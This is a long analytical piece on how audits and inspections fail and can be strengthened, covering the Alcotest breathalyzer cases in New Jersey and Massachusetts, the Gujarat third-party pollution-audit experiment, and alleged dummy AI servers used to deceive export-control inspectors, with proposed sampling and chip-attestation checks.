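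Both firms missed a routine that altered the readings. Fuel cells react more slowly with age and start to read low. When the test on the known solution showed this, the software raised the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. A fuel-cell reading of 0.078% beside an infrared reading of 0.086% could become 0.080%. Draeger had told the state that its two methods were "completely independent". Its programmer, Brian Shaffer, revealed the routine only near the end of his testimony.

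The court accepted the correction because an ageing fuel cell does read low and the adjustment was small. But the correction also made the two methods look more consistent than they were, and their agreement was part of the case for trusting the machine. Two firms with full access to the code overlooked the routine, which suggests that source-code review is useful but can't be relied on to catch everything.

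### Why the court accepted the machine

The Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled in March 2008 that the Alcotest was reliable enough to use in evidence, subject to conditions. The machine had correctly measured known samples in black-box tests, and a fundamental defect in the code would probably have prevented that. Several features also favoured the driver, including the 2,100 ratio and the dropped decimal place. The court found that Base One's remaining criticisms were matters of style or theory.

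Its conditions covered the software, the upkeep of the machines and the evidence that prosecutors had to produce:

- Draeger had to correct the fault that affected third breaths and switch back on a feature, disabled in New Jersey's version, that shuts the machine down after a serious software error.
- Only Draeger could change the code, every printed report had to state the software version, and the state had to give the public and the state bar association detailed notice of changes.
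- The state had to recalibrate each machine every six months instead of every year.
- Prosecutors had to give the defence 12 documents about the machine's condition, including calibration records, and make the officer who ran the test available for questioning.
- Draeger had to offer defence lawyers and their experts training similar to that given to the police.

The court also lowered the minimum breath volume to 1.2 litres for women over 60, because many of them could not produce 1.5 litres and risked being charged with refusing the test.

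These conditions gave defendants more information but did not give independent scientists access to the machine. Denbeaux and colleagues object that New Jersey's contract with Draeger barred the state from reverse engineering the device (taking it apart to learn how it works). In 2008 Nicholas Snow, a Seton Hall University chemist and one of the report's lead contributors, tried to buy an Alcotest for his laboratory. Draeger refused, and a vice president told him that state approval would not change the answer. A review ordered for one lawsuit examines one version of the software at one time, whereas researchers who can buy a machine can keep testing it and publish what they find.

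### The thermometer that a state trooper skipped

The next large failure involved calibration, which *Chun* had made more frequent. To calibrate an Alcotest, a specially trained state trooper heats solutions of known alcohol strength to 34 °C, roughly the temperature of breath, so that they give off vapour. The trooper must check that each solution is within 0.2 degrees of 34 °C, using a thermometer that is traceable to national standards, meaning that an unbroken chain of comparisons links it to them with a known uncertainty.

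A cooler solution gives off less alcohol, so calibrating the machine with one that is too cool makes it treat a weak vapour as a strong one and later read drivers' breath too high. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the Supreme Court of New Jersey cited expert testimony that an undetected one-degree error would shift readings by 7%. In the court's example, the machine reads a true level of 0.075% as 0.082%. A shift of exactly 7% would give 0.080%, which is still enough to convict.

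Prosecutors charged Marc Dennis, a trooper who calibrated machines in five counties, with skipping the thermometer check and falsely certifying that he had followed the procedure. The police discovered the problem themselves. According to *Amended Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (Gold, Menzel and Troso, 2023), a filing for the state bar association, Dennis's superiors investigated his calibrations in the autumn of 2015. He told a lieutenant that he would lie about the matter if asked in court. The police removed him from calibration work that October, and a judge sentenced him to five years in prison in March 2023.

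The safeguards from *Chun* had not exposed him. The bar association had argued in that case that the trooper who calibrated a machine should routinely testify, but the court required only the officer who ran the test to be available. Calibration certificates could go into evidence as ordinary business records, so defence lawyers received them without a routine chance to question the person who had signed them.

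The court rejected the state's argument that skipping the thermometer did little harm. The state had said that two other probes also measured the temperature and that ten things would have to go wrong at once to spoil a result. But Draeger had made and calibrated both probes, so one mistake in its laboratory could affect all the equipment in the same way. Brettell, who designed the procedure, testified that he had added the separate thermometer to catch this kind of mistake. The court adopted a finding that three fairly minor errors could produce a bad calibration that nobody would notice.

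The court ruled that results from machines calibrated without a traceable thermometer were inadmissible and ordered the state to notify the people affected. The state counted 20,667 people. Gold and colleagues count 27,426 tests, a higher figure mainly because it includes tests that never produced a final result. They also report that the state's first round of letters went to about 17,500 people and that about 2,900 letters came back undelivered.

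Nobody could establish how many of the readings were wrong. *Risks of Evidentiary Software* (Schneier, 2021) reproduces the argument that software calculates a breath result, and others can check it on a different device only if someone has kept the sample. But the Alcotest clears each breath from its chamber before taking the next. Eileen Cassidy, for whom the ruling is named, had pleaded guilty based only on the machine's reading and died before the court decided.

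The Supreme Court of New Jersey (2024) was still considering how repeat offenders could challenge an earlier conviction based on one of Dennis's calibrations when prosecutors used that conviction to seek a longer sentence. The evidence included a 180-page spreadsheet of calibrations and solution changes across the state between 2008 and 2016.

### Failed calibrations withheld in Massachusetts

Massachusetts police used a newer model, the Alcotest 9510, which a state laboratory called the Office of Alcohol Testing calibrated and certified. Many defendants jointly challenged the machine. In 2017 a judge found it reliable when properly calibrated, but excluded results from a period when the office had no adequate written calibration procedure. Later that year, defence lawyers discovered that the office had withheld hundreds of worksheets recording failed calibrations.

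A court can't judge whether the laboratory's method works without knowing how often calibrations fail and why. Removing the worksheets for failed calibrations made the method look much better than it was. A failed calibration does not prove that any driver's reading was wrong, since a technician can adjust the machine and try again before police use it.

In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the state's highest court held that the office had committed egregious misconduct. The ruling covered about 27,000 defendants tested from June 2011 to April 2019, who no longer had to prove the misconduct individually. Those who had pleaded guilty still had to show a reasonable probability that they would have decided differently if they had known about the misconduct. Prosecutors could not use the breath results in any new trial.

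The defence lawyers in Massachusetts and the superior officers in New Jersey both found that the weak point was the calibration records. Examining the machine's code would not have revealed the problem in either state.

### Who pays to examine the machine

New Jersey also moved to the Alcotest 9510 after Draeger stopped making the older model. In 2023 the state asked the Supreme Court of New Jersey to rule on the new machine's reliability for all cases at once. In *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham* (2023), the court appointed a judge to hear evidence and suspended prosecutions that rested only on a 9510 reading.

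A dispute over who would pay for Cunningham's experts took up most of the next two and a half years. The appointed judge ordered the state to pay because her case would settle the question for everyone, but the high court overturned the order in October 2023. The public defender's office found that she did not qualify for its help. In July 2025 the high court again declined to make the state pay for experts, although it ordered the state to pay for transcripts. Cunningham then withdrew her challenge.

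The court dismissed the case on 19 December 2025 without deciding whether the machine was reliable, according to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters* (2025). It considered hiring experts itself or bringing in other defendants, but judged that neither was workable and both would cause further delay. Prosecutions based on the 9510 could go ahead, and any driver who doubts the machine must now challenge it individually. A driver facing a conviction has reason to pay a lawyer, but seldom enough reason to fund a software review that would mostly benefit thousands of other drivers.

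Findings from another case give grounds for wanting such a review. Two software engineers working for the defence, Falcon Momot and Robert Walker, examined the 9510's code under a court order that protected Draeger's trade secrets. According to Criminal Legal News' *Clash between closed source forensic tools and confrontation clause*, their preliminary report found that the machine could inflate readings in some conditions, and that it could record a result when too warm without any warning on the printout. Draeger sent them a cease-and-desist letter accusing them of distributing its source code, though Techdirt's *Researchers Find Breathalyzers To Be Just More Faulty Cop Tech* says they had distributed none.

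Defence lawyers also look only for false fails, because a drunk driver who passes has no reason to complain. Breathalyzers could therefore pass many drunk drivers without prompting a lawsuit. Volkswagen's false passes lasted for years under similar conditions, since neither the company nor its customers had a reason to question a clean result.

Irish courts have recently given defendants more access to breath-test machines. In March 2025, Judge Catherine Staines ruled that defendants may apply for a full inspection of the Evidenser machines in police stations. *Drink-driving defendants' right to question breathalyser evidence upheld* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the High Court found no error in the ruling. *DPP loses challenge to court order allowing convicted drink-driver to examine breathalyser* (McCarthaigh, 2026) says the decision could affect dozens of other drivers who are challenging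 their convictions.

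## Pollution auditors in Gujarat, before and after the plants stopped paying them

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had a more direct reason to mislead than the people who falsified or withheld breathalyzer records, who worked for the state and gained nothing from any particular driver's result. Industrial plants hired the auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

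Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when plants no longer choose or pay their auditors. The experiment changed only the arrangements auditors worked under, not how they measured pollution. Auditors then gave far fewer false passes, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution.

### A market for favourable reports

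In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a non-profit that helped to fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court responded by setting up India's first system of third-party environmental audits. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator, oversaw about 20,000 plants and had too few staff to inspect them all.

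Under the court's scheme, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took air and water samples, and sent a report to the plant and the board. An official could then compare each reading with a legal limit.

The scheme's rules included safeguards, but the plant still chose its auditor and negotiated the fee. Each audit team needed four people with relevant degrees and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

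Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that kept the old system during the experiment paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples they reported.

The board thought the reports were unreliable and gave them only a cursory review. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board did nothing with them. The court refused in 2010. A Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016) quotes the court's order that the data must not "collect dust in the archives of the office".

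### Readings just below the limit

An official who looked at a single report would probably have seen nothing wrong. The limit for suspended particulate matter, which includes dust and soot, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre of boiler exhaust. A reading of 140 would have passed, and the official could have disputed it only by having someone measure again.

An official who could not judge any single reading could still spot the false reporting by counting how many readings fell just below the limit and how many fell above it. At plants under the old system, 73% of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit and only 7% were above it, a pattern called bunching. Emissions vary with the fuel, the load on the boiler and the state of the filters, so there is no physical reason for readings to pile up just below a legal limit.

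Accurate readings can also bunch just below the limit. Plants might clean their exhaust just enough to pass, because going further costs money, or regulators influenced by industry might have set a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. In both cases, independent measurements would bunch there too.

Duflo and colleagues tested this with back-checks. A second team independently checked a random sample of the auditors' reported readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.

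| Particulate reading, old system | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Some auditors had apparently written down a safe number without measuring anything, which made clean plants look dirtier than they were.

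The plants could have caused part of the gap between the auditors' readings and the back-checkers'. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, while back-checkers arrived unannounced, so a plant could have run its filters properly only on audit days. An honest auditor would then have recorded a misleading result, as emissions laboratories did when they tested Volkswagen's cars. But this would not explain why audits cost less than the sampling they required.

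Bunching does not show which readings are false, since some plants do emit just under the limit. Auditors who know that someone is looking for bunching can also easily avoid it by spreading their invented numbers more widely.

### Changing who chooses, pays and checks

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 formed a comparison group that went on hiring its own auditors. The new system made four changes:

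1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool of research money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check. The colleges were not competing for this work, because they could audit only a more polluting class of plant.
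4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

To calculate accuracy, the researchers first worked out a score for each pollutant:

*score* = (*auditor's reading* − *back-check reading*) / *standard deviation of back-check readings*

They averaged the scores for water pollutants and for air pollutants separately, then averaged the two. A result of zero meant the auditor agreed with the back-checks overall. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. One weakness of the formula is that a reading that is too high for one pollutant can cancel out one that is too low for another.

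Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some comparison plants. They did not warn the auditors or give the results to the board, so they could see how auditors behaved when not expecting a check.

### Fewer false passes

The table below covers all the air and water pollutants in the study. It counts readings rather than plants because one plant could pass on some pollutants and fail on others. The figures for the new system follow from the paper's regression estimates.

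| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Duflo and colleagues treat the difference as the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as compliant. The new system reduced that share by 81%. Under the old system, the average gap between the auditors' readings and the back-checks was 0.30 standard deviations, and the new system cut it by almost 70%.

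Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

The improvement did not require more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. These firms used the same staff and equipment in both groups, so the difference probably came from their incentives.

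### Less pollution at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimated fall in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

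The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and many of them started far above the limit. One of the water tests measures how much oxygen microorganisms use as they break down waste. Among plants that released water without further treatment, the average back-check result on this test was 191 milligrams per litre, more than six times the limit of 30, so a plant could cut its pollution a great deal and still fail.

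The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. An official who looked only at passes and fails would have missed most of the benefit.

The board's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants responded most, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when the reading was more than ten times the limit.

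The estimated fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false passes. It depends partly on a few comparison plants with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings are real, because those plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also bad.

In each year, about 30% of the plants in the study submitted no audit report, some because they had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them. The final measurements included these plants, and the results suggest that under the old system, especially dirty plants tended not to submit reports.

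Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. They caution that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which changes mattered

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, and their sample was too small to test each one separately. They argue that the parts depended on one another. If auditors earned more but faced no back-checks, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would get more business even with some back-checks. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, a randomly assigned auditor would still have a reason to skip it.

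The timing of the results gives some evidence about individual changes. Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution from the start, before the bonus was introduced, so the first three changes together must have had some effect. Their reported readings then fell gradually during the first year, probably because plants were polluting less, and rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began.

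The bonus may have caused that jump, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. When explaining the bonus, they also showed auditors their first-year accuracy scores. Learning that someone had scored their work could have made auditors more careful even without the money.

Back-checks may themselves have improved reporting. Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently been back-checked at one comparison plant reported more accurately at other comparison plants, perhaps because they realised that checks could now happen there too.

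The Gujarat experiment measured how much false reporting the old system produced when plants chose and paid their own auditors, which nobody could have worked out from common sense. The direction of the result was predictable, and the blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that nobody needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are more honest. The blogger called the old system a "straw-man" and pointed out that some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random to small public works, such as school buildings. But Gujarat had used the old system for more than a decade, and similar arrangements are common elsewhere, including in New York City, where employers hire the auditors who check their recruitment software for bias.

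### What Gujarat adopted in 2015

The board's leaders approved the new system in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audit scheme, did not approve the changes until 2015. From March of that year, software assigned auditors to plants at random, so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the choice. Plants paid a fixed amount. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) shows that the board still planned to assign auditors at random five years later.

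The board did not adopt the on-site back-checks. When the reform began, 3ie announced that auditors would "have their work double-checked for accuracy". But by 2019, 3ie found that officials were only reading the audit reports. A former official said the board had taken up the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests the reason may have been a shortage of staff or money, or pressure from existing auditors.

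This omission is serious because an official who reads a report at a desk may notice a missing page but is unlikely to spot an invented number. Random assignment gives auditors less reason to please a particular plant, but an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no back-checks can still save money by not taking samples. 3ie gives no figures for the accuracy of audits since 2015, so it is unclear how much of the experiment's improvement survived. The board could at least look for bunching in the reports it already has.

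Other states found the system harder to copy. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) decided to exempt medium-risk plants from routine inspections if they submitted an audit by an auditor the board had chosen at random and paid. But 3ie reports that neither Odisha nor Andhra Pradesh, which had also studied the system, had changed its practice by 2019. Neither state already had third-party auditors to draw on.

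India has since adopted national rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). They require auditors to be assigned at random but leave fees to later guidelines and do not require random back-checks. The rules also allow auditors to carry out audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company behind the project), which seems to conflict with random assignment. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails.

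*The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, by two law students in Law and Other Things, argues that this gives officials too much power to override audits and suggests that regulators could review a random subset instead. The national system has been slow to start. In March 2026, the government chose an agency to certify auditors, according to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. In late May, the council was still telling prospective auditors that application forms would be available soon.

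### Fields with few competent auditors

Gujarat had enough auditors for the experiment to work, since more audit firms volunteered than the researchers needed. Engineering colleges could provide qualified back-checkers who did not compete with the audit firms and who could return to the same plant to repeat a standard measurement.

Random assignment offers less protection when only three or four firms are qualified. A company could stay on good terms with all of them, since each would probably audit it again soon. A regulator would also hesitate to disqualify a dishonest firm it could not replace. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need a long time to understand a client, but these also give the auditor and client more time to become close.

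Having few audit firms could help in one respect, because a well-known auditor has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues doubt this would be enough without regulatory oversight, given the recent history of concentrated audit markets in the United States.

Back-checks also deter less when each auditor does only a few audits. If each audit has a 20% chance of being back-checked, an auditor who falsifies *n* audits has a 0.8ⁿ chance of escaping every check. That chance is about 11% for ten false audits and 64% for two. A handful of results is also too few to reveal bunching.

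The payment arrangement is easier to transfer to AI auditing. A regulator can collect a fixed fee from companies and pay the auditor itself, even if there are few auditors. The question of who should pay also comes up in proposals for auditing AI companies.

A regulator with a few specialists of its own could also repeat part of every audit instead of repeating a few audits in full. Suppose an audit contains 50 tests and the auditor has invented the results of ten. If the regulator repeats ten tests, chosen at random after it receives the report, it has about a 92% chance of repeating at least one with an invented result. This works only if the tests are repeatable and the system has not changed since the audit.

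## AI server inspections passed with dummy machines

The back-checks in Gujarat worked because chimneys don't move, so a second team could measure the same one. When the audited goods are movable, their owner can swap them for something else. US prosecutors allege that this happened in 2025 with AI servers, the computers that train and run AI models. According to the indictment, smugglers set up thousands of non-working copies for inspectors in Southeast Asia after sending the real machines to China.

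Super Micro Computer, a Californian company known as Supermicro, made the servers, which held chips designed by Nvidia. Prosecutors charged three people in March 2026. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, has pleaded guilty, while Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty. The company is not a defendant.

### What the inspectors had to establish

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A company needs a licence from the US Department of Commerce to send the chips, or servers containing them, to China or Hong Kong, even from a third country. Sales to other parts of Asia have been easier. In a separate smuggling case in Los Angeles, prosecutors said shipments to Malaysia and Singapore did not need a licence at the time, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

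The controls therefore depended heavily on whether the declared buyer kept the machines. An inspector visiting the buyer had to establish that the servers it had ordered were still there. As proxies, the inspector could use the manufacturer's boxes, the number of machines and the serial numbers on their stickers.

Counting machines and checking their serial numbers works well for catching honest mistakes and ordinary theft. If a machine is missing, the count is too low, and the serial numbers show which one it is. But anyone with a printer can copy a serial number sticker, and an inspector can't tell whether a closed metal case contains the right chips.

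Sellers also rely on documents. In another case, described by the Department of Justice, a man ordering servers signed a certificate stating that a company in Thailand was their end user. For an earlier order, the chipmaker had tried and failed to verify the order's Thai end user. Neither sale went through. A seller that checks a buyer before shipment still has the goods if the check fails.

### The alleged scheme

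The fullest official account is *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a summary of the indictment from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The indictment alleges that Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office, told executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan, from where they went to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

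The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

The indictment calls the buyer only "Company-1". Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identify it as OBON Corp., a Bangkok company important to Thailand's national AI effort. They also name the Chinese technology company Alibaba as one of several final customers. US authorities had not publicly accused either company when Quartz (2026) covered the report, and Alibaba denied any business relationship with OBON or Supermicro.

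As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff became concerned, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor, working with the buyer's executives to manage the auditors' access, and helping to produce false leases so that the buyer appeared to have enough data-centre space for all the servers.

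In August 2025 the compliance team audited a warehouse the buyer had rented. The team counted 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports, but prosecutors say the machines on display were dummies. One auditor was away from the site at the buyer's expense, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*.

The Department of Commerce arranged its own inspection that December, a post-shipment verification visit to check that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same dummies for it. They unboxed the machines, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in Supermicro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work on 18 December, the day before the inspection. During the visit, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the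 officer's questions.

The August audit therefore shared two weaknesses with the earlier cases. The audited party presented something other than what it had bought, and at least one person involved in the audit may have had a reason to overlook this. A more honest auditor who relied on stickers would probably have recorded the same count.

### What Sun admitted

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice (AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026)). His plea agreement requires him to give information and testify if prosecutors ask. A judge will sentence him in September 2027.

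His plea settles his own guilt on those counts, but it doesn't prove every detail in the indictment or establish what Liaw and Chang did. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). His trial was moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Gerut, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, 2026), and EconoTimes now gives a court date of 3 May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

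### Whether the government inspection was fooled

Supermicro's compliance team seems to have been deceived in the August audit. In *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026), the company's chief executive wrote that the schemes "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". Supermicro looks less careless if the government was fooled too, so the claim about federal authorities needs better evidence than his letter.

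Prosecutors have been more cautious about the outcome. Their announcement says the dummies were set up "in an attempt to pass" the Commerce inspection, and an official quoted in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* says the purpose was "to mislead inspectors". Neither says whether the dummies passed. The officer did not see the real servers, but may have noticed that something was wrong.

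The announcement does not explain how investigators first learned of the scheme. They obtained the warehouse footage and knew about encrypted messages between the defendants, but the dates are not public. If they had the footage before the officer arrived, the visit may have been a way to collect evidence. If they got it afterwards, the officer may have accepted the dummies as real. Prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March 2026, about three months after the inspection, so any deception of the government probably did not last long.

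Reviews of company records did not expose the scheme. Gerut reports that in 2024 a Supermicro director examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had evaded export controls, although the alleged smuggling was already under way. A larger sample might not have helped, because the defendants allegedly falsified the documents that a reviewer would read.

A second internal investigation ended in August 2026. Supermicro (2026) announced that the investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. The company dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development, and its board adopted all the recommended changes to export compliance. The announcement does not describe those changes.

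### How many machines to test

An inspector does not need to test every server to find a large fraud. Suppose that a tenth of the machines are fake and the inspector switches on 30, chosen at random. Each choice has a 90% chance of landing on a genuine machine, so the chance of missing every fake is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042, or about 4%.

If a share *f* of the machines is fake and the inspector tests *n* of them, the chance of missing every fake is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The total number of machines hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample.

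| Share of machines that are fake | Chance of missing all fakes with 10 tests | With 30 tests | With 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | Under 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.1% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

Testing a small sample can easily miss a few fakes, but it severely limits how many servers a smuggler can divert. A smuggler who wanted an even chance of passing 30 tests could replace only about 2.3% of the machines, or 48 out of 2,107. The alleged scheme used dummies on a huge scale, and if every machine in the warehouse was a dummy, switching on one would have exposed the scheme.

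In another case, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, alleged in August 2026 that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. If dummies had replaced those 74, an inspector who tested five of the 130 at random would have had only a 1.3% chance of picking no dummies.

These figures assume that the test always detects a fake. If it detects a fake with probability *q*, the chance of missing every fake becomes (1 − *fq*)ⁿ. When the smuggler has copied the stickers, a sticker check has a *q* of zero, so that chance is 1 however large *n* is. Reading all 2,107 stickers would therefore reveal no fakes, while 30 tests of a feature the smuggler can't copy would probably expose the fraud.

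The sample must also be random, and the buyer must have no influence over it. The inspector should start from the manufacturer's shipping list, use the agency's own device to draw serial numbers on site, and ask to see those machines. If the buyer cannot produce one and says it is under repair or at another site, the inspector should count it as a fail until someone finds it. Otherwise the buyer could use the same excuse for every missing server.

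The buyer could also move the same genuine machines from one inspection to the next and change their labels. Inspectors can make this harder by visiting all the sites at once or by putting their own numbered seals on the machines they check. Some of the dummies from the August audit allegedly reappeared in December. If inspectors had sealed them in August, finding one of those seals on a machine with a different serial number would have been suspicious even to someone who knew nothing about servers.

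### Switching on the chosen machines

Switching on a server is the simplest way to catch a non-working replica. The inspector watches a technician unpack, connect and start the machine, then compares the chip model and serial number on the screen with the shipping list. The technician should work for the agency or a firm it has hired, since an employee of the buyer could rig the demonstration.

This takes much longer than reading stickers. If each server took an hour to unpack, test and repack, a sample of 30 would keep two technicians busy for about two days. A server with eight of these chips can draw around 10 kilowatts under heavy load, and an ordinary warehouse may not have enough power or cooling to run it for long, but a short test at low load would usually be enough. Testing costs little compared with the price of the servers, which sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars each,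 although honest buyers may worry about damage and warranties.

Genuine servers sometimes fail to start. If 1% of them do, a sample of 30 at an honest site has a 26% chance of including at least one failure. The inspector therefore needs a second step, such as opening the case to look at the chips, before treating a server that doesn't start as a fake.

A smuggler who expected this test could put a cheap computer in each dummy and program it to display the right model and serial number. To catch this, the inspector could have the machine run a large calculation that only the real chips could finish in time, with its network cable unplugged so that it could not pass the work to another computer. But this adds to the inspector's work, and a specialist would have to design the calculation.

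Electricity records can also help check a buyer's claim that its servers are in use. At 10 kilowatts each, 2,107 servers could draw up to 21 megawatts, and an official could ask the power company whether the site had used close to that much. This would not help with servers still in their boxes, but a buyer that stores thousands of expensive servers for months should have to explain why, since they lose value quickly as newer chips come out.

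### Asking the chip to prove its identity

A stronger check gives each chip an identity that nobody can read off its surface. The manufacturer stores a secret number, called a private key, inside the chip and keeps a matching public key in its records. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, including the H100, already contain such keys. An inspection would work as follows:

1. The inspector's device generates a new random number, called a challenge, and sends it to the chip.
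2. The chip uses its private key to calculate a signature for that number and sends it back.
3. The device checks the signature with the public key on the manufacturer's list and displays a match or no match.

Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but in practice only the holder of the private key can produce one. The challenge has to be new each time. Otherwise, a smuggler could record the chip's reply before exporting the chip, then play the recording to the inspector. If the challenge is a long enough random number, it will practically never repeat.

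The inspector needs no knowledge of cryptography and gets a result as simple as a sticker check. The inspector can also test every chip, because the process is automatic once the machines are running. If the 2,107 servers had eight chips each, a full check would need 16,856 signatures, which a computer could collect without anyone opening a case.

A valid signature shows that the chip with the right key has just answered, but it does not show where the chip is. A dummy with an internet connection could forward the challenge to the real chip in China and pass on its reply. The inspector can prevent this by connecting directly to the server and cutting off its other connections, including any hidden radio link. The signature also does not show which software or model the chip is running, and proving that requires further measurements.

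A well-equipped laboratory may be able to extract a private key from a chip and put it in a fake. Doing this for each of 16,856 chips would be very expensive, but a design flaw that exposed many keys at once would make the check useless. Inspectors would also depend on the chipmaker to keep an accurate list of keys and on their own agency to protect the testing device. If an insider added false keys to the list, a dummy could produce a match.

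The extra cost per chip should be low for chips that already have keys. Most of the money would go to software, secure records and support for inspectors. Older chips without suitable keys would still need a physical check.

### Estimating location from signal delay

An agency could also measure how long a reply takes to arrive. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so if a signed reply comes back after *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 100*t* km away.

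Suppose an agency runs a reference computer in Bangkok and receives a signed reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds. If the signals travel through fibre, the chip must be within about 500 km, and the nearest part of China is roughly 800 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 1,700 km from Bangkok, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply. Radio signals travel faster than light does in fibre, so a cautious agency would allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time. That raises the limit to 750 km, which still puts the chip outside China.

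A smuggler can slow a signal down but cannot make it travel faster than light. Forwarding the challenge to China would therefore add delay and expose the dummy. This works only if the agency controls the reference computer and the smuggler has not copied the chip's key. A smuggler with the key could answer from an ordinary computer in Bangkok.

A late reply is much weaker evidence, because the cause may be a busy network or an indirect cable route. The time the chip takes to calculate its signature also makes it seem farther away. Treating every late reply as a violation would produce many false fails. The agency could instead repeat the test, use reference computers in several cities and send an inspector only to buyers whose chips never reply quickly enough.

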